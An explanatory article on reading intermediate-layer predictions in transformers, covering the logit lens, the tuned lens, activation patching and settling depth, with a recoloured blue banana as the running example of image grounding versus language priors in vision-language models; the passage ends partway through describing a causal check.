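# Reading predictions from the intermediate layers of language and vision-language models

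## What an intermediate prediction is and why its depth matters

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Normally, the model converts only the state after the last layer into a prediction. But the state after an earlier layer has the same format, so a researcher can convert it too and see which word the model would have produced if the computation had stopped there. That word, together with the probabilities of all the other candidate words, is an intermediate prediction.

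The predictions from the first layer to the last form a prediction trajectory. The early predictions are often unrelated to the final answer. The settling depth is the layer at which the final answer becomes the top prediction and remains so through the last layer. Researchers measure this depth in both text-only models and vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It is harder to interpret in vision-language models, because a model that settles early may have quickly picked up the relevant part of the image or may have used only the wording of the question.

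### From text to a prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each token position.

Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a position from other positions, and in these models only from earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it:

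$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after $\ell$ layers and $F_\ell$ is what the next layer adds, which also depends on the vectors at earlier positions through attention. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this. The word ranked first at a middle layer may therefore not be the model's final prediction.

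After the last layer, $L$, the model applies a final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Then comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised vector gives one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

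The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If the logit of "yellow" exceeds that of "blue" by 2, then "yellow" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, regardless of the other logits. The logit lens computes an intermediate prediction by replacing $h_L$ with $h_\ell$ in the same formula.

Two predictions can agree on the top word and still differ a good deal. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

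$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the final layer gives "yellow" 0.9 and "blue" 0.1, while an earlier layer gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top word is the same, but the divergence of the earlier prediction from the final one is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.31, so anyone reporting a KL divergence has to state the order.

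A transformer computes a prediction at every position in its input. For a question, the relevant prediction is the one at the answer position, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. This is normally the last position of the prompt, where attention can draw on the whole question and the image. If the answer has several tokens, the model runs again for each later token, so a reading at the answer position covers only the first.

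### How an image enters the model

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, a connector maps those vectors to the width of the language model's residual stream, and the language model generates text from them. The connector can be as simple as a two-layer MLP. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) uses one in every model to compare different ways of delivering the same image vectors.

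In the commonest design the image vectors become tokens. The model places them in the input sequence next to the text, $h_0 = [\tilde{Z}; H]$, where $\tilde{Z}$ holds the converted image vectors and $H$ the text vectors. From then on the image tokens pass through the same layers as the words, and each has a residual stream of its own. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, describe this as the dominant approach and cross-attention as its cheaper rival. With cross-attention the sequence contains only text, and extra blocks between or inside the layers let the text positions look up the image:

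$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CA}(h, \tilde{Z})$$

$\mathrm{CA}$ is the lookup and $\alpha$ is a learned number that starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered language model. This is the gated version; others omit $\tanh(\alpha)$. In the plain form of this design, the image vectors have no position in the sequence, and the layers do not update them.

The first design has many variations. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studies eleven open models, ten of which put the image into the sequence. The LLaVA models do this with an encoder and an MLP. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and projects raw image patches directly, while Emu3-Chat converts the image into discrete tokens from the same vocabulary as words. The eleventh model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, uses cross-attention instead.

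The model's design affects what a layer-by-layer reading can show. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens to check whether layers linked to image-faithful answers and layers linked to errors from the language prior contribute differently when the model hallucinates an object. They did in four of five models. In Llama-3.2-Vision the difference was small and not significant ($d = -0.18$, $p = 0.43$), and the paper's explanation is that layers interleaved with cross-attention do not form the single trajectory that the logit lens decodes. This is probably not a general obstacle. Cross-attention still adds its result to the residual stream at the text positions, so there is something to read at the answer position, and Vankadaru and DuTell obtained about the same accuracy from an untrained intermediate readout on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision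 as on the LLaVA models. But a cross-attention model has no image tokens, so it cannot be used for experiments that read or edit the stream at the image's own positions.

### The blue banana

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studies ten vision-language models. Its introductory example is a photograph of a banana recoloured blue. When asked what colour the banana is, the model answers "yellow".

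"Blue" would have been the grounded answer. A grounded answer depends on the relevant evidence in the input, so it would change to "red" if the banana were recoloured red. "Yellow" comes from the language prior, meaning the answer the model favours from the text alone. Experimenters can establish the prior by asking the question without the image. Vankadaru and DuTell do this for each model separately, and count an image as a conflict for a model only if that model favours the prior's answer when the image is absent. They then track the margin, which for the banana is the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "yellow". The margin is positive when the model favours the answer supported by the image and negative when it favours the prior's answer.

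Whether "yellow" is a mistake depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs recoloured images, such as a blue strawberry, with two prompts: what colour is this strawberry, and what colour is a strawberry usually? The remembered colour is the correct answer to the second prompt, and the picture is a distraction. The analysis keeps only the images for which the model answers both prompts correctly, so that errors from a model that can't do the task aren't counted as conflicts between picture and memory.

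Researchers have worried about language priors for about as long as visual question answering has existed. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) introduced a dataset that pairs every question with two similar images that have different answers, so no fixed association between question and answer can be right for both. All the models it compared did significantly worse on the balanced data.

A language prior is one kind of shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. For a single question, a shortcut is a cue that often gives the right answer without the evidence the question asks about. The word "banana" is such a cue for "yellow", because most photographs of bananas show yellow ones. When the banana in the photograph is yellow,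 the shortcut and the evidence give the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which of them the model used.

Correct answers of this kind are common. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy. Some of that accuracy must come from lucky guesses, since many of the questions are multiple choice. They also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average without access to the X-rays.

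*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46% of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Luck matters even more here, because at least one of five independent random guessers would be right on 76% of four-option questions. The 46% is therefore a poor measure of how often any one model relies on a shortcut. The accuracy gained from adding the image is more informative. It ranged from 0.012 on a set of medical exam questions to 0.773 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, so benchmarks evidently differ enormously in how much they require the image.

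### Where the answer settles and what it rests on

Someone who wants to understand the banana answer therefore needs to find out at which layer it settles and what the settled answer is based on.

The depth at which an answer settles does not by itself show whether the answer is grounded in the image. "Yellow" could settle early because the word "banana" is enough to produce it, and "blue" could settle early because the image is clear and the object fills the frame. Either could also settle late. Settling depth is a property of one run of the model on one input, whereas grounding concerns what the answer would have been on a different input, which that run does not include. Depth and grounding might still be correlated in some models and on some questions, for example if shortcuts are quicker than looking at the image, but that has to be measured.

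Early evidence suggests that depth is a poor proxy for success. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues recorded the layer at which the image's answer overtakes the prior's, which is related to the settling depth but not quite the same. This happens on average 60% of the way up in LLaVA-OneVision and 66% in InternVL2, yet the image's colour finishes ahead of the prior's at the final layer in 96% of cases in the first model and only 58% in the second. The size of the final margin tracked success much better than the depth of the crossover did. They call the finding preliminary because the comparison covered seven models of similar size.

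Activation patching copies hidden states between runs on two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the hidden states, then runs the second with one chosen state replaced by its saved counterpart, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For the banana, the two inputs are a yellow and a blue version of the photograph with the same question. If a state from the yellow run changes the answer from "blue" to "yellow", that state carries colour information which the later layers use. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.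 Both tests concern only the difference between the two inputs, so a pair of bananas that differ in colour cannot show where the model represents that the object is a banana.

Reading a state and patching it can give very different results. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine models at layers chosen from the crossover just described, copying states from the run with the normally coloured object into the run with the recoloured one. Replacing the states at all positions changed the answer from the image's colour to the usual one in 60 to 84% of cases. Replacing only the state at the last position, where they had read the intermediate predictions, did so in 0 to 1%. This is probably because the later layers were still retrieving the colour from the image tokens and soon corrected the swapped state. An intermediate prediction can therefore favour "blue" at a depth where the final answer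 does not yet depend on the state being read.

### Who uses these measurements

How much the second task matters depends on the purpose. Engineers who want to save computation can largely ignore it. They use early exit, which stops the run at an intermediate layer once the prediction there is good enough. That prediction needs to agree with the model's own final output, whether or not that output is grounded. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) points out that the speedup is limited if only a small fraction of tokens can exit before the last layer.

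Others use trajectories to detect errors. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the intermediate prediction spreads over the vocabulary at every layer, and trains a small classifier on these measurements to separate supported answers from hallucinated ones. The classifier beat the strongest earlier detector of its kind in all twelve combinations of three language models and four question-answering benchmarks. Such a detector needs only a reliable statistical link between the shape of the trajectory and the correctness of the answer. It can work even if no one knows why the link holds, but it may then fail without warning on a new kind of question.

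People who check whether a model's answers are faithful to its input care mainly about the second task. Vankadaru and DuTell mention medical scans and driving, where unexpected images matter most and the answer is equally fluent whether or not the model used the image. A radiologist who gets "no abnormality" from such a system needs to know whether a scan showing a tumour would have produced a different answer.

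## Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix: the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to obtain intermediate predictions. It requires no training, only one ordinary run of the model and one extra matrix multiplication per layer. The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post about GPT-2 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

### The procedure

To read the layers at the answer position:

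1. Run the model once on the prompt and store the residual stream vector $h_\ell$ after each layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each stored vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding and apply the softmax.
4. Record the top token, the rank and probability of any tokens of interest, and the KL divergence from the model's final output.

Descriptions of the method differ on whether step 2 includes the normalisation. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025), a toolkit for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, includes it, while the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as $W_U h_\ell$, without it. Dividing the vector by its size multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so omitting this division changes the probabilities but not the ranking. Omitting the learned factors can also change the top token, because they stretch some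 coordinates more than others.

The result also depends on which vector the experimenter stores. Wang's toolkit can record the separate outputs of attention and the MLP as well as the running sum. Multiplying an MLP's output by the unembedding shows which words that MLP promotes, but it doesn't give an intermediate prediction, because the MLP's output leaves out what earlier layers added to the running sum.

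The measurements in step 4 show different things. The top token is the easiest to display, but it doesn't show which other tokens scored almost as high. nostalgebraist therefore also plotted the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model ranks first in its final output. A token ranked third out of some 50,000 is nearly the prediction already, but a plot of top tokens would not show it. The KL divergence also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens that nobody thought to track.

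### What the lens leaves out

Because the layers only add to the residual stream, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, can write the model's final logits as a function of any earlier state:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

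At the last layer, no later layers remain to add anything, so the logit lens reproduces the model's output exactly. At an earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

Nobody trained that shortened model, so its output may not make sense. Removing a single layer usually does little harm. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, and only the loss of the first layer made the predictions much worse. But the lens removes all the remaining layers at once, which means 22 layers when it is applied after layer 10 of a 32-layer model.

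Replacing those layers' contributions with zero is also somewhat arbitrary. If they add roughly the same vector on every input, that vector is part of every final prediction, but the lens always omits it.

### A toy model with three words

A toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream, no normalisation and a vocabulary of three words. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for yellow and (−1, −1) for red. A word's logit is the dot product of its row with the residual stream state.

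Suppose the state after some layer is (0.2, 1.0). The logits are then 0.2 for blue, 1.0 for yellow and −1.2 for red, so the lens predicts yellow with a probability of 64%. The remaining layers add (1.8, 0.2), and from the final state of (2.0, 1.2) the lens predicts blue with a probability of 69%.

Suppose a second model stores the first state rotated clockwise by 90 degrees, as (1.0, −0.2). The rotation loses no information, because turning the vector back recovers the original. The later layers can compensate by adding (1.0, 1.4) to reach the same final state as before. But the lens now gives blue at the earlier layer too.

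| State | Blue | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (0.2, 1.0) | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| Same state, rotated (1.0, −0.2) | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Final state in both models (2.0, 1.2) | 69% | 31% | under 1% |

Both models hold the same information at the early layer and give the same final answer. But in the lens's readout, the first model switches from yellow to blue, while the second favours blue from the start. Anyone measuring settling depth would conclude that the second model settled earlier.

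Comparing the early reading with the final output does not expose the problem. The KL divergence, with the final distribution as the first argument, is 0.36 for the original state and 0.12 for the rotated one. The rotated state looks closer to the final output only because of the direction in which the model stores it.

nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 with an arbitrary rotation at each layer, and that the lens would not work on it. Whether the lens works on a given model is therefore an empirical question.

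### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The logit lens worked rather well on GPT-2. nostalgebraist ran a 48-layer version of the model on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. Many of the early readings were wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", the lens gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". The lens can thus converge on the model's final output even when that output is wrong.

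The very early layers often gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though not every position went through all these stages. By the middle layers, the token the model finally predicted usually ranked near the top.

The input tokens, by contrast, seemed to disappear immediately. Each position starts with the vector of its own input token, and GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to read them out, so applying the lens before the first layer essentially returns the input. After one layer, the reading was already closer in KL divergence to the final output than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change and called the jump surprising.

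nostalgebraist softened this claim in an addendum to the post after readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance. Measuring the divergence from the input instead of from the output gave a much smaller jump. Input tokens also often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Some trace of the input evidently remains, at least for some tokens.

The word "plasma" shows why that trace matters. The test prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" to explain one meaning of the word, then began a second sentence that repeated the phrase. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first occurrence to copy it, in a form or at a position where the lens did not show it as the prediction. At the first occurrence,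 the rank of "plasma" did stay unusually high through the layers.

A word that appears late in the lens may therefore have been available to the model much earlier. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers can rely on information that never shows up as a top-ranked token. Barez and colleagues note that later layers also don't necessarily use a word that the lens shows.

According to nostalgebraist, the lens works on GPT-2 for two reasons. The first is the residual connection. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the stream almost unchanged is easy to learn, and layers tend to keep using the same directions unless there is a reason to switch. The second is weight decay, a training method that pulls the weights towards zero, in effect by penalising the sum of their squares. This favours many small changes over one large one. As a rough illustration, a change of size 1 in one layer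 adds 1 to the penalty, whereas ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Together, the residual connection and weight decay would produce a stream that moves gradually towards the output in a fixed set of directions. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, they do not explain the sudden jump at the first layer.

Later work gives some support to the idea of gradual refinement. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the direction that would reduce the prediction error fastest. At every layer, 95% or more of the updates pointed at least slightly in that direction. The alignment was weak, never above 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but far stronger than for random vectors of the same dimension.

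*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) offers another reason as a best guess. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" whether or not the text goes on to mention sport. Many later computations can use that concept, so storing it in one consistent direction is efficient. Some of those computations end with the model producing the word "basketball", which would pull the stored direction towards the word's row in the unembedding. If this is right, the lens should work best for single-token concepts and less well for anything the model does not normally put into words.

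### Models on which the lens fails

The success on GPT-2 did not carry over to every model. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the GPT-Neo family and found that the lens extracted little of use. A modified version kept the model's last layer and skipped only the layers between it and the state being read:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_{L-1}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This helped only partly. In an example that Belrose and colleagues show from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readings made no sense before layer 21.

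They also found that the lens worked poorly on BLOOM and on OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's OPT family. In more than half the layers, the top word was often the input token itself, whereas in GPT-2 the input seemed to disappear after one layer. For a prompt that ends in "Answer:", such a lens could return a colon through half the network while the model is already computing the colour of the banana.

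Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations besides the non-zero average output of the omitted layers. First, a few coordinates of the residual stream can have very large values that appear only at certain depths. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates emerge at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the state from there on. Second, the overall pattern of variation drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. The unembedding fits the last layer's pattern and may fit earlier layers progressively worse.

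The lens also does not suit every architecture. It relies on each layer normalising its own input and leaving the running sum unnormalised, as in almost all current models. Some older models normalise the sum itself after each layer. Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their evaluation for this reason.

In newer models, the early layers can still be unreadable with the logit lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the network. It generally became useful at about 62% of the depth. On two harder prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in keyboard characters, it gave mostly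 noise in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues still call it a very useful tool in the layers where it works.

The Mars example also shows that a readable word can be an intermediate step rather than a provisional answer. "Mars" was a correct step towards "red", so a change of top word from "Mars" to "red" does not mean that the model corrected a wrong answer.

### Bias, and why a trajectory is not a changing belief

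Belrose and colleagues argue that the logit lens is biased, so its trajectories do not support the interpretation that a model is revising its answer from layer to layer, for example from a yellow banana to a blue one as it processes more of the image.

Let $q_\ell(v)$ be the probability that the lens at layer $\ell$ gives to token $v$, averaged over all positions in a large body of text, and let $p(v)$ be the same average for the final output. Here, the lens is unbiased if $q_\ell(v) = p(v)$ for every token. An unbiased lens can still be wrong about individual predictions. For example, if the lens and the final layer both give "blue" 2% on average, the lens is unbiased for that token even if it puts the probability in the wrong places. If the lens gives "blue" 10% on average while the final layer gives it 2%, the lens is biased, even if it separates blue objects from yellow ones well.

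Bias is measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$. Belrose and colleagues found a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Because bits use base-2 logarithms, 4 bits mean that the lens underestimates the probabilities of tokens the final layer favours by a factor of $2^4 = 16$ on (geometric) average, and 5 bits mean a factor of 32. By comparison, the average predictions of two complete models of very different size, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

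This bias rules out reading the trajectory as a rational agent's beliefs. Such an agent may expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will, on average, lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate today. Otherwise others can exploit it with bets. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.1% at some layer, and the final layer gives it 3%. At the lens's odds, a ticket that pays one dollar if the model outputs "the" costs a tenth of a cent but returns three cents on average. Anyone who knows the direction of the bias can keep buying such tickets at a profit.

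If the toy model's later layers add (1.8, 0.2) to every state, the lens will show a shift towards blue on every input. This shift carries no information about the banana, because it only reflects the constant that the lens left out at the earlier layer.

GPT-2's output step adds a related constant to each token's logit, which depends on the token but not on the input. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a forum post, found that this constant correlates with how common the token is ($r = 0.656$). Removing it changed the rank that the logit lens gave at layer 0 from 43 to 910. A common word can therefore rank high in a reading from an early layer largely because it is common.

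Removing the bias would not be enough to treat the readings as the model's beliefs. The definition of bias compares averages over a whole dataset, so a lens could match those averages and still be predictably wrong on a subset such as questions about fruit. For the banana experiment, comparing two inputs is more useful. The experimenter can run the blue and the yellow photograph with the same question and compare the margin between "blue" and "yellow" across the two photographs at each layer, which largely cancels out a constant preference for either word.

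### Checks before trusting the lens on a new model

The last layer is the place to start, because there the lens must reproduce the model's own output. A mismatch often means an error in the normalisation. Some software returns states that have already passed through a normalisation layer, and normalising them again applies the learned factors twice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses the lens to study how models count letters, first checks whether each stored vector has already been normalised.

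A correct result at the last layer does not show that the code is reading the right vectors at earlier layers. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for running open models. Layers of Qwen and Llama models had returned a tuple whose first element was the hidden state, but after the change they returned the hidden state directly. Code that took the first element would then get only a slice of the hidden state, with no error message, and this caused bugs in many experiments. The nnterp library has a built-in logit lens and covers more than 50 model variants, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. When it loads a model, it tests whether the outputs have the expected shape and whether changing a state changes the result. Dumas reports that these tests caught the Transformers problem on the first day, but calls them sanity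 checks rather than guarantees.

Comparing two independent implementations is a stronger test. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a newer tool that supports models up to Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4. Its developers compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other tools and found several errors in the others. DeepSeek V4 keeps four parallel residual streams at each position and merges them just before the final normalisation, so the logit lens has to be changed to include the merging step.

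Once the code is right, the next step is to find the layers where the readings are meaningful. A sample of ordinary text is enough to compute, for each layer, the KL divergence from the final output, the bias, and how often the top word is just the input token. Prompts with a known intermediate step, like the one about Mars, also help, because a good match to the final output alone can mislead, as the rotated state showed. It is best to use this material to choose the layers before looking at the experiment. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its analysis to the last ten layers because romanised word fragments were legible there. This is a sensible precaution against noise, but those fragments were also the object of the study, so the study can't show that they are absent from earlier layers.

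The choice of tokens needs the same care. "Blue" may be a different token when it is capitalized or follows a space, and probability may shift from one variant to another between layers without changing the model's answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tracks "yes" and "no" through the layers of Llama and Qwen models by summing the probabilities of all such variants, including the Chinese equivalents for Qwen. If two candidate answers begin with the same token, they need to be reworded to begin with different tokens before they can be compared at the answer position.

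If the readings fail these checks at the layers being studied, the experimenter can analyze only later layers or train a correction for each layer.

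## Training a translator for each layer: the tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a small learned correction to the logit lens at each layer. Belrose and colleagues designed it around the faults they had found in the logit lens. Because layers store information in different directions, they multiply the state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$. To make up for the average output of the omitted layers, they then add a learned vector $b_\ell$. The result goes through the ordinary logit lens:

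$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ a translator. It defines an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Training changes only the translators, not the model.

The three-word toy model shows what the matrix can do. In the version with the rotated early state, a quarter turn anticlockwise restores the original:

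$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.0\\-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

With this matrix and no added constant, the lens gives "yellow" 64%, as it did for the unrotated version. But if the later layers add (1.8, 0.2) to every unrotated state, training would also set $b = (1.8, 0.2)$, because that best matches the final output. The lens then gives "blue" 69% at the early layer, the same as at the last layer. A tuned lens gives the best estimate of the final output that an affine map can make from the state, and its top word can differ from that of the state itself. *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the method's software library, describes the output in much the same way.

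### The training target

Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's final output $p$ and the lens's prediction $q_\ell$, averaged over many positions in ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big]$$

The translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token. Suppose a text reads "The banana was ripe" and the model predicts "yellow" after "was". Training on the true token would reward the translator for finding signs of "ripe" in the hidden state, even if the model never uses them. The lens could then become a better predictor than the model it is supposed to describe. Training on the model's output removes that incentive. It also teaches the lens to reproduce the model's mistakes, which is necessary for studying them.

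Belrose and colleagues keep the model's unembedding partly because a new one for each layer would be larger and harder to train than a translator. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a translator's matrix has about 17 million entries, whereas each layer's new unembedding would have about 205 million. When they tried training new unembeddings, they needed more steps and larger batches, and the predictions were often worse.

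### Recipe and cost

Each translator starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens equals the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then run 250 steps of gradient descent with $2^{18}$ tokens per step, or about 65 million tokens. Where possible, they use text from the validation set of the model's pretraining data. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) follows the same recipe for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

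Larger models are harder, because the size of the matrix grows with the square of the model's width. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, report that earlier trained lenses covered models of at most 20 billion parameters. They restrict the matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction:

$$A_\ell = I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,B_\ell C_\ell$$

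Here $B_\ell$ has only $r$ columns, $C_\ell$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. At a width of 4,096 with $r = 64$, the two matrices together have about 3% as many parameters as a full matrix. This reduction let them build 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including lenses for the separate outputs of attention and the MLPs.

In their tests on GPT-2 Small, the low-rank lens with $r = 64$ was nearly as good as the full-matrix lens, with an average KL divergence from the model's output of 0.600 against 0.543. But the two lenses agreed on the top word in only 70% of cases, averaged over layers, and in 57% at the first layer. At $r = 384$, the low-rank lens has as many parameters as the full one and a marginally lower divergence, but agreement was still only 79%. Settling depth depends on the top word, so two competently trained lenses can give different depths for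 the same run.

### Better predictions, and earlier ones

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on models of up to 20 billion parameters. They mainly used perplexity, which measures how uncertain a prediction is on real text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens in every case, including on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and a far lower bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

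A better lens usually makes predictions readable at earlier layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) examines how a model produces "worst" after "It was the best of times" by decoding what individual components add to the residual stream. With the logit lens, the relevant components are legible only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, a unit in layer 3 promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite". The apparent starting point moves by about six layers although the model and text are the same, so a reported depth means little unless the reader knows which lens was used.

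A translator trained for one layer works fairly well on nearby layers. Belrose and colleagues applied each translator for Pythia 12B to the other layers and recorded how much the prediction error rose. The increase was small for nearby layers and larger when the two layers' patterns of variation were less similar (Spearman correlation −0.78 between similarity and the increase in error). This suggests an easy way to check a settling depth. When the top word changes between layers 14 and 15, the cause may be a change in the state or the switch to another translator. Applying the same translator to both layers helps to tell which.

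A tuned lens can also work on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On general text, the divergence between the lens's predictions and Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

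Adding images is a bigger change than chat training. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators on about 1.15 million image tokens. The share of readings that made sense was only 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on one of four models, and it was lower on the other three. On one model, the tuned lens did better in the early layers but 31 to 44 points worse in layers 24 to 31. This is probably because the training target means little at these positions, since models are not normally trained to predict what follows a piece of an image. The result is therefore weak evidence about the answer position, where the model makes a real prediction.

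### Two causal checks

A lens can closely match the model's final output without relying on the same features as the model. For example, a translator could predict "yellow" from a feature that often accompanies yellow objects but that the later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues devised two tests to check whether a lens and the model rely on the same features.

The first test, causal basis extraction, finds the directions in the residual stream that matter most to the lens and checks whether they also matter to the model. It needs a way to erase one direction. Setting the state's component along that direction to zero can push the model into a state it never normally reaches, so they replace the component with its average over a dataset. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and an average state $\bar h$, the erased state is

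$$r(h, v) = h + \big((\bar h - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, is the average change in output that the erasure causes:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

A numerical search finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers erase each direction from the model's hidden states at all positions, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

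At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, so ranking the directions by either one gave nearly the same order. Every direction that was important to the lens was also important to the model. Directions with very little influence on the lens still had a slight influence on the model, so the lens misses some of what the later layers use.

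The second test, stimulus-response alignment, compares the directions in which the lens's and the model's outputs change, because both can react strongly to an erasure while one moves towards "blue" and the other towards "yellow". The experimenters replace the part of a state that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions with the same part of a state from a randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's final log-probabilities.

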